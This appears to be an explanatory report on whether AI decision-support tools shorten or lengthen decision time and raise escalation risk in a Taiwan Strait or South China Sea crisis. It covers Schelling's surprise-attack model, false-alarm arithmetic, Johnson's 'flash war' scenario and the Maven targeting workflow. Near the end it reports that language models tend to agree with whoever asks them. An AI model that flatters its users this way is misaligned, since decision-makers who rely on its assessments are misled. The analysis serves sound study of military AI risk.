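# AI decision support and decision time in a Taiwan Strait or South China Sea crisis

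## What a crisis would involve and who would have to decide

A military decision support system is software that gathers and analyses information and may recommend an action, but a person makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades, above all in air defence. Newer versions use artificial intelligence, in the form of programs trained on data, to pick out ships and missile launchers in satellite pictures, merge reports from many sensors into one map, and draft options for a commander. The United States and China are both fielding or developing such tools. Their forces operate closest together in the western Pacific, around Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

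Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off China's south-eastern coast. China regards it as Chinese territory and has never renounced using force to take it. The United States has no treaty duty to defend Taiwan, but it sells the island arms and has long left open whether it would fight. Further south, China claims most of the South China Sea, where the Philippines, Vietnam and others have competing claims. The United States does have a defence treaty with the Philippines, which covers attacks on Philippine ships and aircraft there.

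### How a confrontation could start

The simplest way for a crisis to begin is by accident. US and allied ships and aircraft routinely operate close to those of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and a collision or a shot could set off nationalist anger on either side. *China’s Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Holliday, Logan and colleagues, 2023) puts this first among the likely triggers, ahead of a misread move in space or cyberspace and a deliberate Chinese use of force. There are many opportunities for such an accident in the South China Sea. *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a record 163 PLA operations there that year. China's coast guard also more than doubled its presence around Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim.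 An accident like this is over in seconds, so leaders hear of it afterwards and have to work out what happened.

A quarantine or blockade of Taiwan would unfold far more slowly. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for the island and call it law enforcement. A blockade is an act of war that closes the ports by military force. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025) expects that in a blockade the coast guard would intercept Taiwanese commercial ships while the navy held off foreign forces. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University, writing in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, thinks China would find a blockade relatively easy. He also sees an advantage for Beijing in military action short of invasion, because China could call it off and still present it as a successful punishment.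 A blockade could last for weeks, but many events within it would happen fast. During the December 2025 exercise, Taiwan sent out 14 coast guard vessels to shadow 14 Chinese ones, one to one, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research group at George Mason University, and any of those pairs could have collided.

Of the ways a crisis could begin, an exercise that turns out to be cover for an attack bears most directly on warning time. China held two large named exercises around Taiwan in 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A in April and Justice Mission 2025 at the end of December. Reed, Connell and Walberg's *Creeping Closer* gives an hour-by-hour account of the December exercise. The PLA announced it at about 7:30 in the morning on 29 December, which was early Sunday evening in Washington. Roughly an hour later, the PLA said it was practising strikes on mobile ground targets. Taiwan declared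 a state of high alert at 10:00. The PLA fired live rockets the next morning. Taiwan counted 27 impacts, and Taiwanese media reported that ten fell inside the 24-nautical-mile zone around the island, closer than in any earlier live-fire drill.

Chinese state media called this a "cold start", an exercise from a standstill. Taiwan's defence ministry responded that its intelligence agencies had seen irregular activity several days before. So there was warning, but it was hard to know what the activity meant. Specialists still disagree about that, even with the full record. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* describes the drills as a rehearsal for seizing the Penghu Islands and parts of eastern Taiwan. Reed and colleagues think the PLA's operations aim more to erode confidence and complicate decisions than to prepare for an immediate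 invasion.

China's military activity in the autumn of 2026 was even harder to interpret because China announced no exercise. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in early November, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The official said the force was larger than in Justice Mission and had simulated attacks on other militaries and on cities. China described its aircraft carrier's part as routine. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, judges that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. The aircraft counts do not settle whether it was one exercise. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, reports 294 Chinese military flights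 around Taiwan in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Taiwan's defence ministry reported no joint combat patrol on the busiest day, which had 49 aircraft.

Taiwan's military has conceded, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor, that China now needs less time to move from routine training to a large exercise. *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) cites officials who say the constant Chinese presence leaves Taiwan's forces less time to respond to a crisis. In the CSIS study of the purges, Bonny Lin measures how long Beijing takes to arrange a response, and that time has grown. In 2024 China launched exercises three to four days after a Taiwanese act it objected to. In 2025 it took 19 days in April and 12 in December, perhaps because so many senior officers had vanished. The Taiwanese officials are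 talking about how long forces already at sea need to change what they are doing. The two findings can both be true, but only the Taiwanese one concerns how much time a defender has.

### Distances and travel times

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and a ballistic missile crosses it in minutes. The missile's flight time is roughly √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. This formula assumes the most efficient launch angle and ignores air resistance, the powered climb and the curve of the Earth. The table applies it to missiles and adds a jet at 900 km/h and a ship at 20 knots. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they are good enough to show which decisions fit into the time available.

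| Route | Distance | Ballistic missile | Jet | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese coast to Taiwan, narrowest point | 130 km | under 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 3½ hours |
| Okinawa (US bases in Japan) to Taipei | 640 km | not applicable | 43 minutes | 17 hours |
| Chinese coast to Guam | 3,000 km | 13 minutes | 3⅓ hours | 3½ days |
| Guam to Taipei | 2,750 km | not applicable | 3 hours | 3 days |
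| Hawaii to Taipei | 8,100 km | not applicable | 9 hours | 9 days |

China has weapons that can make these short flights. The Stimson Center's *Runway Trap* reports that it has more than 2,000 short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. One of these, the DF-11A, has a range of 600 km, which it would cover in about six minutes by the same formula. Truck-mounted launchers can also fire large rockets about 500 km. Guam, the US island territory with the bomber base nearest to Taiwan, is within the 4,000 km range of the DF-26, a larger missile described in CSIS's *Dong Feng-26 (DF-26)*. SlashGear's *How Fast Can A Hypersonic Missile From China Reach The US?* estimates the flight to Guam at ten minutes by dividing distance by speed, which assumes that the weapon flies at full speed all the way.

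These numbers matter most to whoever has aircraft on the ground. In the Stimson Center's simulation, two older types of Chinese missile keep Taiwan's main fighter bases shut for more than two weeks. An air force in that position has a strong reason to launch its aircraft on the basis of a warning, before the first missile lands. The United States also has to act early, though on a longer timescale, because its ships need days to arrive from Guam or Hawaii. To have an early effect, they must leave early, and China will see them go.

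### Two clocks and who may authorize what

In any such crisis, therefore, a ship's captain, a pilot or a targeting cell (the staff who choose and assign targets) would make tactical decisions in seconds to hours, while presidents, the Central Military Commission in Beijing and allied governments would make political decisions in hours to days. How far a tactical event commits political leaders depends on who has the authority to order which actions.

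Under standing rules of engagement, a US unit commander has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a clear show of hostile intent, without asking Washington. Anything beyond self-defence needs orders, which pass from the president through the secretary of defense (since 2025 also styled secretary of war) to the head of Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress approves. Washington has also agreed to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from bases in Japan, except in Japan's own defence, and that consultation takes hours at least.

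In China, the decision on how to handle an unplanned incident moves to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, as soon as the news reaches Beijing. Drew Holliday, an adviser in the US defence attaché's office there, describes this pattern in a chapter of the volume by Holliday and colleagues. A retired senior PLA officer told him that the channel then has "only two nodes: national leadership and the commander on the scene." The leadership looks for the political root cause, settles on guiding principles and derives a strategy from them. Until it has done so, the PLA typically stops talking to the other side, and in past cases it has stayed silent for roughly 12 to 24 hours. The foreign ministry may still accept messages in those hours, but Holliday knows of no channel that would carry them to the commission in time.

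American commanders would thus want information most when China was releasing the least. Holliday adds that the commission's first military orders, though meant only to steady the situation, may narrow later political choices, which matters for anyone counting on slower political decisions to correct rapid tactical ones. The account rests on a handful of historical cases and on conversations with Chinese officers, and Holliday doubts that the procedure exists in writing. The account also predates the purge of the commission. In January 2026 investigations removed the commission's senior general and the chief of its joint staff. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that, as of late October, the commission's only members were Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, a general whose career has been in discipline and personnel.

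Xi has long claimed the right to make all military decisions as the commission's chairman. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, argues that in practice Xi used to leave the PLA much of its institutional autonomy, and that the purges put this in doubt. Christensen worries about the advice Xi will get, since newly promoted officers have strong reasons to report only good news. In an unplanned crisis, the longest delay on the Chinese side may well be the wait for Xi's own attention, which better sensors would do little to shorten.

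### The decision loop, the kill chain and the place of AI

Military writers usually describe decisions as a loop, devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act, and then observe again, because the action has changed the situation. Orienting means interpreting what one sees using experience and expectations, and Boyd thought it was the most important step. A side that completes the loop faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists. The kill chain is a narrower scheme for striking one target. The US version's steps are find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage and assess.

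AI can help at almost every step. Image recognition helps to find and fix targets, and software that fuses radar, satellite and signals data helps to track them. Other programs match weapons to targets, rank the options and assess the damage afterwards. Language models can summarize reports and draft plans. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System covers much of this range, and the PLA is developing counterparts. The help is uneven across Boyd's loop. Software speeds up observing a great deal, and it also speeds up the part of orienting that involves plotting positions on a map. It can generate a guess about what the other government intends, but the November surge shows that a fuller count of ships does little to settle that question.

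With a decision support system, a person decides whether to engage a target. An autonomous weapon, as Pentagon policy defines it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The distinction is clear in principle but less so when an officer has ten seconds to approve the system's recommendation, and when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

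Escalation is a rise in the intensity or geographical scope of a conflict. It is inadvertent when the side that causes it neither intended nor foresaw it. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. The time available for deliberation affects both. The decision window, W, is the time between the first sign of an event and the moment after which a response loses its value. Sensing and processing take up part of this window, S, and carrying out the response takes up another part, E. People have the rest to interpret, consult and choose, so the deliberation time is D = W − S − E.

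If a missile's flight lasts six minutes, detecting and identifying it takes two, and launching the response takes one, people have three minutes to decide. Software that cuts detection and identification to thirty seconds would give them four and a half minutes, if nothing else changes. But the commander may order the response ninety seconds sooner, or superiors may come to expect a quicker answer. The opponent may also buy faster tools, which would reduce the total time available.

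In a blockade or an ambiguous exercise, W is days long, and leaders don't have to decide within a missile's flight time. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes a different source of pressure. Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to say what an event means, so an earlier warning lets them raise readiness, send surveillance aircraft or call allies before they understand what they are seeing. The other side may read each of those steps as preparation for an attack. The commentary also acknowledges that delay can be dangerous and that early warning can strengthen deterrence. The effect depends on whether people use the ninety seconds, or the extra day, to think or to act sooner.

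## Theory: when faster decisions make escalation likelier

Much of the theory on whether faster decisions lead to escalation is about nuclear war, and some of it is older than modern AI, but most of the reasoning also applies to a strike on an airfield or a fleet.

### The time budget

Deliberation time is what remains of the decision window after sensing, processing and execution. In an invented example, a US commander on Guam has 120 minutes from the first sign that China is preparing to strike the island to get the bombers away. Staff need 90 minutes to collect and process reports, and the aircraft need 20 to get away, which leaves 10 minutes to decide. Software that cut the staff work to 10 minutes would leave 90 minutes to decide. But Chinese planners may also have faster software and may need less time between the first visible preparations and the launch, which would shorten the 120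 minutes.

| Case | Window | Sensing and processing | Execution | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 120 min | 90 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| AI, same window | 120 min | 10 min | 20 min | 90 min |
| AI, shorter window | 40 min | 10 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| AI, still shorter window | 30 min | 10 min | 20 min | none |

The software saves 80 minutes, so the commander has less time than before only if the window shrinks by more than 80 minutes. At 30 minutes, the commander must either act on the software's output as it stands or lose the bombers.

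A missile's flight time doesn't depend on anyone's software. What AI can shorten is the time before launch, when the attacker finds targets, assigns weapons and gets approval. In the harshest case, both sides start at the same moment and whoever finishes first wins. Side A's window is then the whole of B's cycle, W_A = S_B + D_B + E_B, and A's deliberation time is at most

D_A = D_B + (S_B + E_B) − (S_A + E_A).

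If the two sides have equally fast machines, the terms in brackets cancel out and A can deliberate for exactly as long as B does. Either side can then get ahead only by deliberating less. In a blockade, by contrast, the window depends mostly on how long Taiwan's fuel and food last. Faster targeting software doesn't make them run out any sooner, so nearly all the time it saves goes to the people deciding.

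Some Chinese scholars call the end point of such a race a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warns that competitive pressure could push armed forces to hand control to machines at that point, and that people might then be unable to manage escalation or end the war.

Leaders who believe that war has become faster can also give up deliberation time before any crisis begins. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has explored this danger since his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk, describes two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control over choices on the battlefield. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can win a conflict sooner but can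 also lose one sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains that a government that fears losing before it can make a reasoned decision may plan to launch its nuclear weapons on warning, before the attack has landed, or may authorize subordinates in advance to launch them. Both policies cut the leaders' deliberation time on purpose. The belief that war has become faster is enough to cause this, even if it is wrong. A conventional equivalent would be a standing order to return fire as soon as the software reports an attack.

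### Fear of being struck first

A householder goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears can reinforce each other until two governments that both want peace go to war, and looked for a model in which this could happen to rational players. A later edition of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the full working.

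In the simplest version, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. If h is below 1, both sides prefer peace. But each knows that there is some probability, P, that the other will attack anyway, by mistake or out of irrationality. Holding back is then worth (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Holding back is better as long as

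P < 1 − h.

When h is 0.5, each side can tolerate up to an even chance that the other will attack. Below that limit, each side can see that the other has no reason to strike, so worrying about the other's fear does not increase its own. Above the limit, both attack at once.

Military AI could move this limit in either direction. If it helps an attacker destroy most of the other side's aircraft on the ground, h rises and the limit falls. With h at 0.9, a side should strike first once it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of being attacked. Better surveillance raises the limit, because an attack gains less when the victim sees it coming. Schelling multiplies h by the probability of achieving surprise, so if h is 0.5 and an attacker achieves surprise only half the time, the limit rises from 50 to 75 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the logic. Whether AI makes a crisis around Taiwan more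 stable depends partly on whether it helps more with finding aircraft and launchers or with detecting an attack.

Schelling described how warning systems can make rational fear spiral. A warning system can miss an attack, or it can raise a false alarm that leads a government to attack by mistake. With a given budget, making one of these errors rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will usually tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its opponent then has more to fear and may do the same, leaving both sides in more danger even though each step was reasonable.

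Both sides would gain from an agreement to use less sensitive warning settings. Schelling points out that neither could check whether the other was keeping it, because the settings depend on how long people will wait to be sure. Neither could check software settings either, since a setting may be a single number in a program, which satellites can't photograph. Schelling also warns that some improvements in warning technology could lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

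His remedy is to protect the forces. He argues that if you expect the other side to strike first, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which a tenth would survive. A side that can survive a first strike has less need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. In the Guam example, hardened shelters and spare airfields would lengthen the time available to decide, whatever software either side had bought.

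### What one warning is worth

How much to trust a warning depends on how common real attacks are, as well as on how good the system is. Suppose 1 in 100 of the Chinese build-ups a system examines is preparation for an attack, and the system flags 95 per cent of the real preparations and 5 per cent of the harmless build-ups. Out of 10,000 build-ups, 100 are preparation for an attack, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A warning is therefore right in 95 cases out of 590, or about 16 per cent of the time. An officer who has heard that the system catches 95 per cent of attacks could easily think a warning means an attack is almost certain.

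A second, independent check with the same error rates would confirm about 90 of the 95 real cases and only 25 of the 495 false ones. The chance of a real attack after both warnings is about 78 per cent. Each independent warning multiplies the odds of a real attack by 19, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

A second check on the same data adds much less, because it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. The same decoys can fool two programs that analyse the same satellite picture. If the second program confirms 99 per cent of the real cases but also repeats 80 per cent of the false alarms, 94 real cases and 396 false ones remain, and the probability rises only from 16 to 19 per cent. Staff who believed the two checks were independent would put the probability at 78 per cent. Software that merges many feeds into one map can encourage this mistake, since one doubtful report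 may appear as several. A check that can fail for different reasons, such as an intercepted order or a pilot's own sighting, is worth waiting for. Getting one takes time, which is a good reason to want the 90 minutes in the Guam example.

Schelling's spiral would make each warning less likely to be right. If a frightened government resets the system to catch 99 per cent of real preparations and accepts false alarms from 15 per cent of harmless build-ups, the number of warnings rises from 590 to 1,584, of which only 6 per cent are correct.

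Tension also changes the calculation. If officials already think there is a 20 per cent chance that a build-up is real, a single warning from the original system raises that to 83 per cent. But the 20 per cent is a judgement about Beijing's intentions, and an accurate sensor won't correct that judgement if it is wrong.

### When a precaution looks like preparation

A 16 per cent chance of attack does not justify starting a war, but it is enough to justify moving aircraft. If moving them means losing 1 unit but would save 10 in an attack, the expected saving is 1.6 units, so a careful commander gives the order. The danger is that the other side's software then detects the movement, its officers raise their own estimate of an attack, and they take precautions too. In Schelling's simplest game, each side's probability of attack, P, is fixed and known, but here every precaution raises it.

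Dennis Phua, in the RSIS commentary, describes this as warning that outruns understanding, because leaders act before they know what the other government intends. Extra surveillance flights may look like a search for targets. Consulting allies may reassure them but convince the opponent that a coalition is forming. After a while, leaders are responding partly to reactions their own measures caused. This can happen without a faulty sensor or a reckless officer, so rules that keep a person in control of the machine would not prevent it.

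Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can leaders reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow later options before leaders are confident about what is happening?

Calling in more analysts does well on all four questions. Moving fighters to other airfields is visible, but the aircraft can return the same day. Sending a carrier group towards Taiwan is visible for days, and recalling it may look like a retreat. A public promise to fight does badly on all four questions.

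Leaders can use the questions to sort the possible responses, but not to determine how much confidence each one needs. This is hardest to judge for slow responses. Ships take days to reach Taiwan, so if leaders wait until they understand a build-up, the ships may arrive too late. Phua's main example, China's Joint Sword-2024A exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, also isn't a case in which the danger came true. Governments could not tell whether the exercise was a political signal or preparation for a conflict. They increased their monitoring, and no war followed.

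### Attacking the network that makes the decisions

A force that relies on software to decide quickly gives its opponent a reason to attack that software early. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two 2023 games in which 29 experienced national security professionals chose which part of a rival's network to attack. When they knew how much AI the rival had, they tended to target the parts that process information and support decisions, hoping to slow the rival down and give people on both sides a chance to respond. Chinese military doctrine also strongly emphasises paralysing an enemy's command network.

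The players also saw that a strike on a large data centre could look like an attack on the population, because these centres often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. Cutting communications might leave the rival's software working from old information and giving worse advice. An attack meant to slow the rival down could leave its leaders more frightened and less well informed.

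Losing the software would be alarming because a force that relies on it could no longer act in time. In the Guam example, the force has adapted to a 40-minute window using software that cuts processing from 90 minutes to 10. Without it, processing alone would take more than twice the whole window. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses this danger in a policy brief on AI and "decision advantage", the hope of deciding better and faster than the enemy. If leaders discover that someone has tampered with an important AI system when war seems close, they may doubt that their forces will work later and deliberately escalate while they still can.

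Sharing command systems between nuclear and conventional forces creates a further danger. Horowitz generally doubts that a fast conventional defeat would undermine nuclear deterrence, because nuclear powers already plan for such defeats. He makes an exception here because a purely conventional attack on a shared system could put nuclear forces at risk. The victim may think it is losing the ability to retaliate, even if the attacker thinks it has hit only a targeting network.

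### Errors that spread, and machines that react to each other

CSET's brief also covers unintended escalation. Software that is insecure, badly trained or applied to the wrong problem can give decision-makers false information. An attack that uses AI, or interferes with the enemy's AI, can cause unforeseen failures. Global Challenges Foundation (2025) adds the risk of systems that cannot adapt when circumstances change. According to CSET, leaders want AI to reduce uncertainty, but relying on it creates new uncertainty about when it will fail.

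Faster decisions leave people less time to catch mistakes. Suppose an analyst takes 15 minutes to notice that the software has labelled a fishing boat as a warship. The analyst can correct the label before anyone acts on it if the decision takes an hour, but not if it takes ten minutes. Faster software can therefore do more damage than the staff it replaced, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

The risk grows when two automated systems respond to each other. ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* describes a white paper by the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who feared that failures in software for choosing targets or answering incoming missiles could cascade into accidental fighting. The usual comparison is with the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted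 to one another. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that military AI have something like the "circuit breakers" stock markets introduced afterwards, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too violently. But nobody has the authority over both navies in the Taiwan Strait that a stock exchange has over its traders, and a government that paused only its own systems would have to trust the other side not to take advantage.

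*Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) gives the most detailed story of this kind, a fictional "flash war" in 2030. At 6:30 one morning, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel. At 7:20 the American decision support system recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House sends a bomber over the strait. The Chinese system detects more American military communications, raises its threat level and recommends a limited pre-emptive strike on US forces. Chinese leaders approve the strike at 7:50. At 7:55, 85 minutes after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear response.

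Johnson presents the story as an illustration, not a prediction, and a footnote allows for a different ending in which commanders buy time. That ending deserves more attention. The war in the story moves so fast because leaders on both sides approve each recommendation within about five minutes, whereas in Drew Holliday's account of real Chinese crisis procedure, Beijing spends the first 12 to 24 hours working out what happened. For the story to come true, AI would have to change how leaders behave as well as how quickly their staff work.

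### Nuclear stalemate and risks at sea

Johnson wrote the scenario to test the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s. If two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, neither will start a nuclear war. Because both know this, they may feel freer to risk a smaller fight. A secure nuclear balance between the United States and China could therefore make a clash over Taiwan or a reef more likely.

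Scholars disagree about how likely a small clash is to escalate. In what Johnson calls the red-line model, fear of nuclear war limits the fighting, so a small clash carries little risk of a large one. In the brinkmanship model, there is no reliable limit. Governments get their way in a crisis by raising a shared risk that events will slip out of control, and sometimes events do. Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and thinks that AI strengthens it by leaving less time to calm things down and adding new ways to misread the other side. Fictional scenarios can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not that it is likely, because their author decides what everyone does.

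Johnson also borrows an analogy from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, better brakes don't make the game safer, because the drivers go faster to frighten each other. Similarly, if better decision tools make leaders feel more in control of a crisis, the leaders may push it further and use up the safety that the tools provided. The analogy applies to a government that is using risk to get its way, but a government that only wants to know whether an exercise is real has no reason to take more risks.

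Horowitz is more hopeful about the effects of secure nuclear forces. He argues that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less it needs risky uses of AI such as automated nuclear warning. The two arguments are compatible. As China's arsenal grows, Beijing may have less reason to automate its nuclear forces but may also take more risks at sea, where both sides are introducing decision support most quickly.

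### Why speed might calm a crisis

The simplest argument for faster tools is that they save time when little is available. Missiles are getting faster in any case, and Horowitz notes that quicker detection could "buy back time" for leaders to consider their response. With more time, people can reason rather than rely on snap judgement, and a false warning is less likely to lead to a hasty attack. Refusing the software would not stop the opponent from shortening the window. In the Guam example, a commander who kept the old 90-minute process when the window fell to 40 minutes would be worse off than one with AI.

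Good information also reassures leaders. Suppose that officials fear a 20 per cent chance of attack and the warning system from the earlier example stays silent. Because the system catches 95 per cent of real preparations, the probability falls to about 1.3 per cent. In an ambiguous exercise, leaders who can see that no troops are boarding ships have less reason to take the visible precautions that worry Phua. CSIS complains that writers on accidental escalation tend to leave out this calming effect. It also argues that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That is plausible for a program trained on decades of exercises and patrols, but less so for missile warning. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train missile-warning software on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones. The software's estimate of how rare attacks are would therefore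 depend on the data they gave it.

Speed could also deter an attack. A government that hopes to seize an island before anyone can respond needs the defenders to be slow. If they can detect the move and respond within hours, the attempt looks less attractive. The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025), from an Australian series that Microsoft supports, applies this reasoning to the Indo-Pacific. It argues that China has more ships and weapons in the region, so the United States and its allies need to gain their edge from precision, speed and coordination. The article concedes that false or tampered data could mislead the software. The defenders also may not be the faster side. CNAS (2023) lists five ways in which military AI could destabilize US-China relations, and the first is a set of improvements that together give China a military edge.

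Horowitz adds that many of the gloomier arguments assume that armed forces will behave foolishly. Commanders want weapons that work, and they test them. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, least of all to a machine. Tired or angry people also make deadly mistakes, some of which software might prevent. AI surveillance would not necessarily leave nuclear forces exposed, either. To destroy a mobile missile launcher, an attacker has to find it, pass on the location and get a weapon there before it moves, and would have to do this for all the launchers at nearly the same time.

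The CSIS games offer some evidence for the optimists. Players defended an ally against a nuclear-armed rival whose moves the organizers had fixed in advance. One group knew how the rival's AI compared with their own, and the other did not. CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how the groups responded to the initial crisis or how they rated the nuclear risk. Players in both groups looked for diplomatic ways out. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the group without this information about the AI hit back harder.

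With only 29 players, the games could have missed quite large differences. More importantly, both groups faced a rival with AI. The games varied what players knew about that AI, not how fast anyone had to decide, so they can't show whether speed is dangerous. They do give some reason to think that secrecy about AI is dangerous, and both governments keep a lot secret.

### What theory cannot settle

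Theory identifies the conditions under which faster tools would cause escalation, but it does not supply the numbers needed to tell whether those conditions hold. The time budget shrinks only if the window shrinks by more than the software saves, and nobody outside the two armed forces knows how much faster either side's preparations for a strike have become. Schelling's limit depends on how much a surprise attack would gain, and the false-alarm calculation depends on how often a build-up is real preparation for an attack. Even with good estimates of all three, we would not know whether leaders would use extra time to think. Horowitz sets out both sides of the argument at length and concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between them.

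Horowitz expects people's trust in a technology to change over time. When it is new, they tend to trust it too much. After some accidents they trust it too little, even as it improves, and may then ignore a system that could have exposed a false warning. With experience, their trust comes closer to matching how reliable the technology is. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest in the early period of overconfidence, and that slightly too much distrust may even be useful in missile warning, where somebody ought to doubt the machine. He calls this model notional and gives no dates for the stages. The United States and China could also be at different stages when a crisis comes, with one side trusting its software too much and the other ignoring good advice.

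## US systems in use: Maven and the joint command network

The best public evidence of how much time AI saves comes from the Maven Smart System, the software that US forces use to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones were filming more than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, has written a book about the project. The officials behind Project Maven were thinking mainly of China, but the first programs were trained on video from the Middle East because American drones were flying there.

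Project Maven's first program went into use in the Middle East in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. It picked out people, vehicles and buildings in video from small drones. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, then went to Palantir, a data-analysis company, with an idea for a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot and use its coordinates to aim a weapon. That map became the Maven Smart System.

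### One target, step by step

The 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force based in North Carolina, did more than any other army unit to turn Maven into a targeting tool. One evening in the summer of 2020, a program scanned satellite pictures for the corps's soldiers and picked out a disused tank. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), the soldiers checked the choice and agreed with it, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

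The current version covers more of the kill chain. The table follows one target, such as a missile launcher filmed by a drone, through the process described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts video, satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Choose which feeds to look at |
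| Detect | Draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it | Nothing yet |
| Validate | Presents the label for review | Confirm or reject it |
| Select | Moves the target into a shared list | Check that attacking it is lawful and set its priority |
| Match | Ranks the available weapons | Choose one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse |
| Strike | Passes the details to the firing unit | Give the order and fire |
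| Assess | Shows new pictures and stores the damage report | Judge whether the strike worked |

People still make every choice that commits the United States to an attack, but the software determines what they look at first. It also makes each step easy. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes a March 2026 demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Three mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a detection, which then moved into the list of possible targets. Staff used to transfer the same information manually between eight or nine separate systems.

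In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. None of these reflects the political meaning of a strike. A launcher on the Chinese mainland and one on a ship at sea may be equally easy to hit, but Beijing would see the two strikes very differently. Someone has to supply that knowledge, and the staff who choose weapons may not have it.

### What language models add

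The programs that draw the boxes use computer vision, which recognises objects in pictures. Maven also contains large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text. Manson says these speed up related work rather than find targets in the pictures. For example, they answer questions about uploaded documents and help decide which intelligence the United States may share with an ally. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, received several proposed courses of action and took one forward in the same window.

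Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses satellite pictures, told Manson that language models can look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Interpreting intent is much harder than labelling a ship. A model can detect that a Chinese build-up resembles earlier exercises, but there is no record of an invasion of Taiwan to compare it with.

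According to Manson, the US military is also starting to try out models that judge whether a plan would work. She warns that models tend to agree with whoever is asking. One safeguard, having the model check its answer before showing it, probably helps less than it seems to, because the model may repeat its own mistake, just as a second program may repeat the first one's mistake when both look at the same satellite picture.

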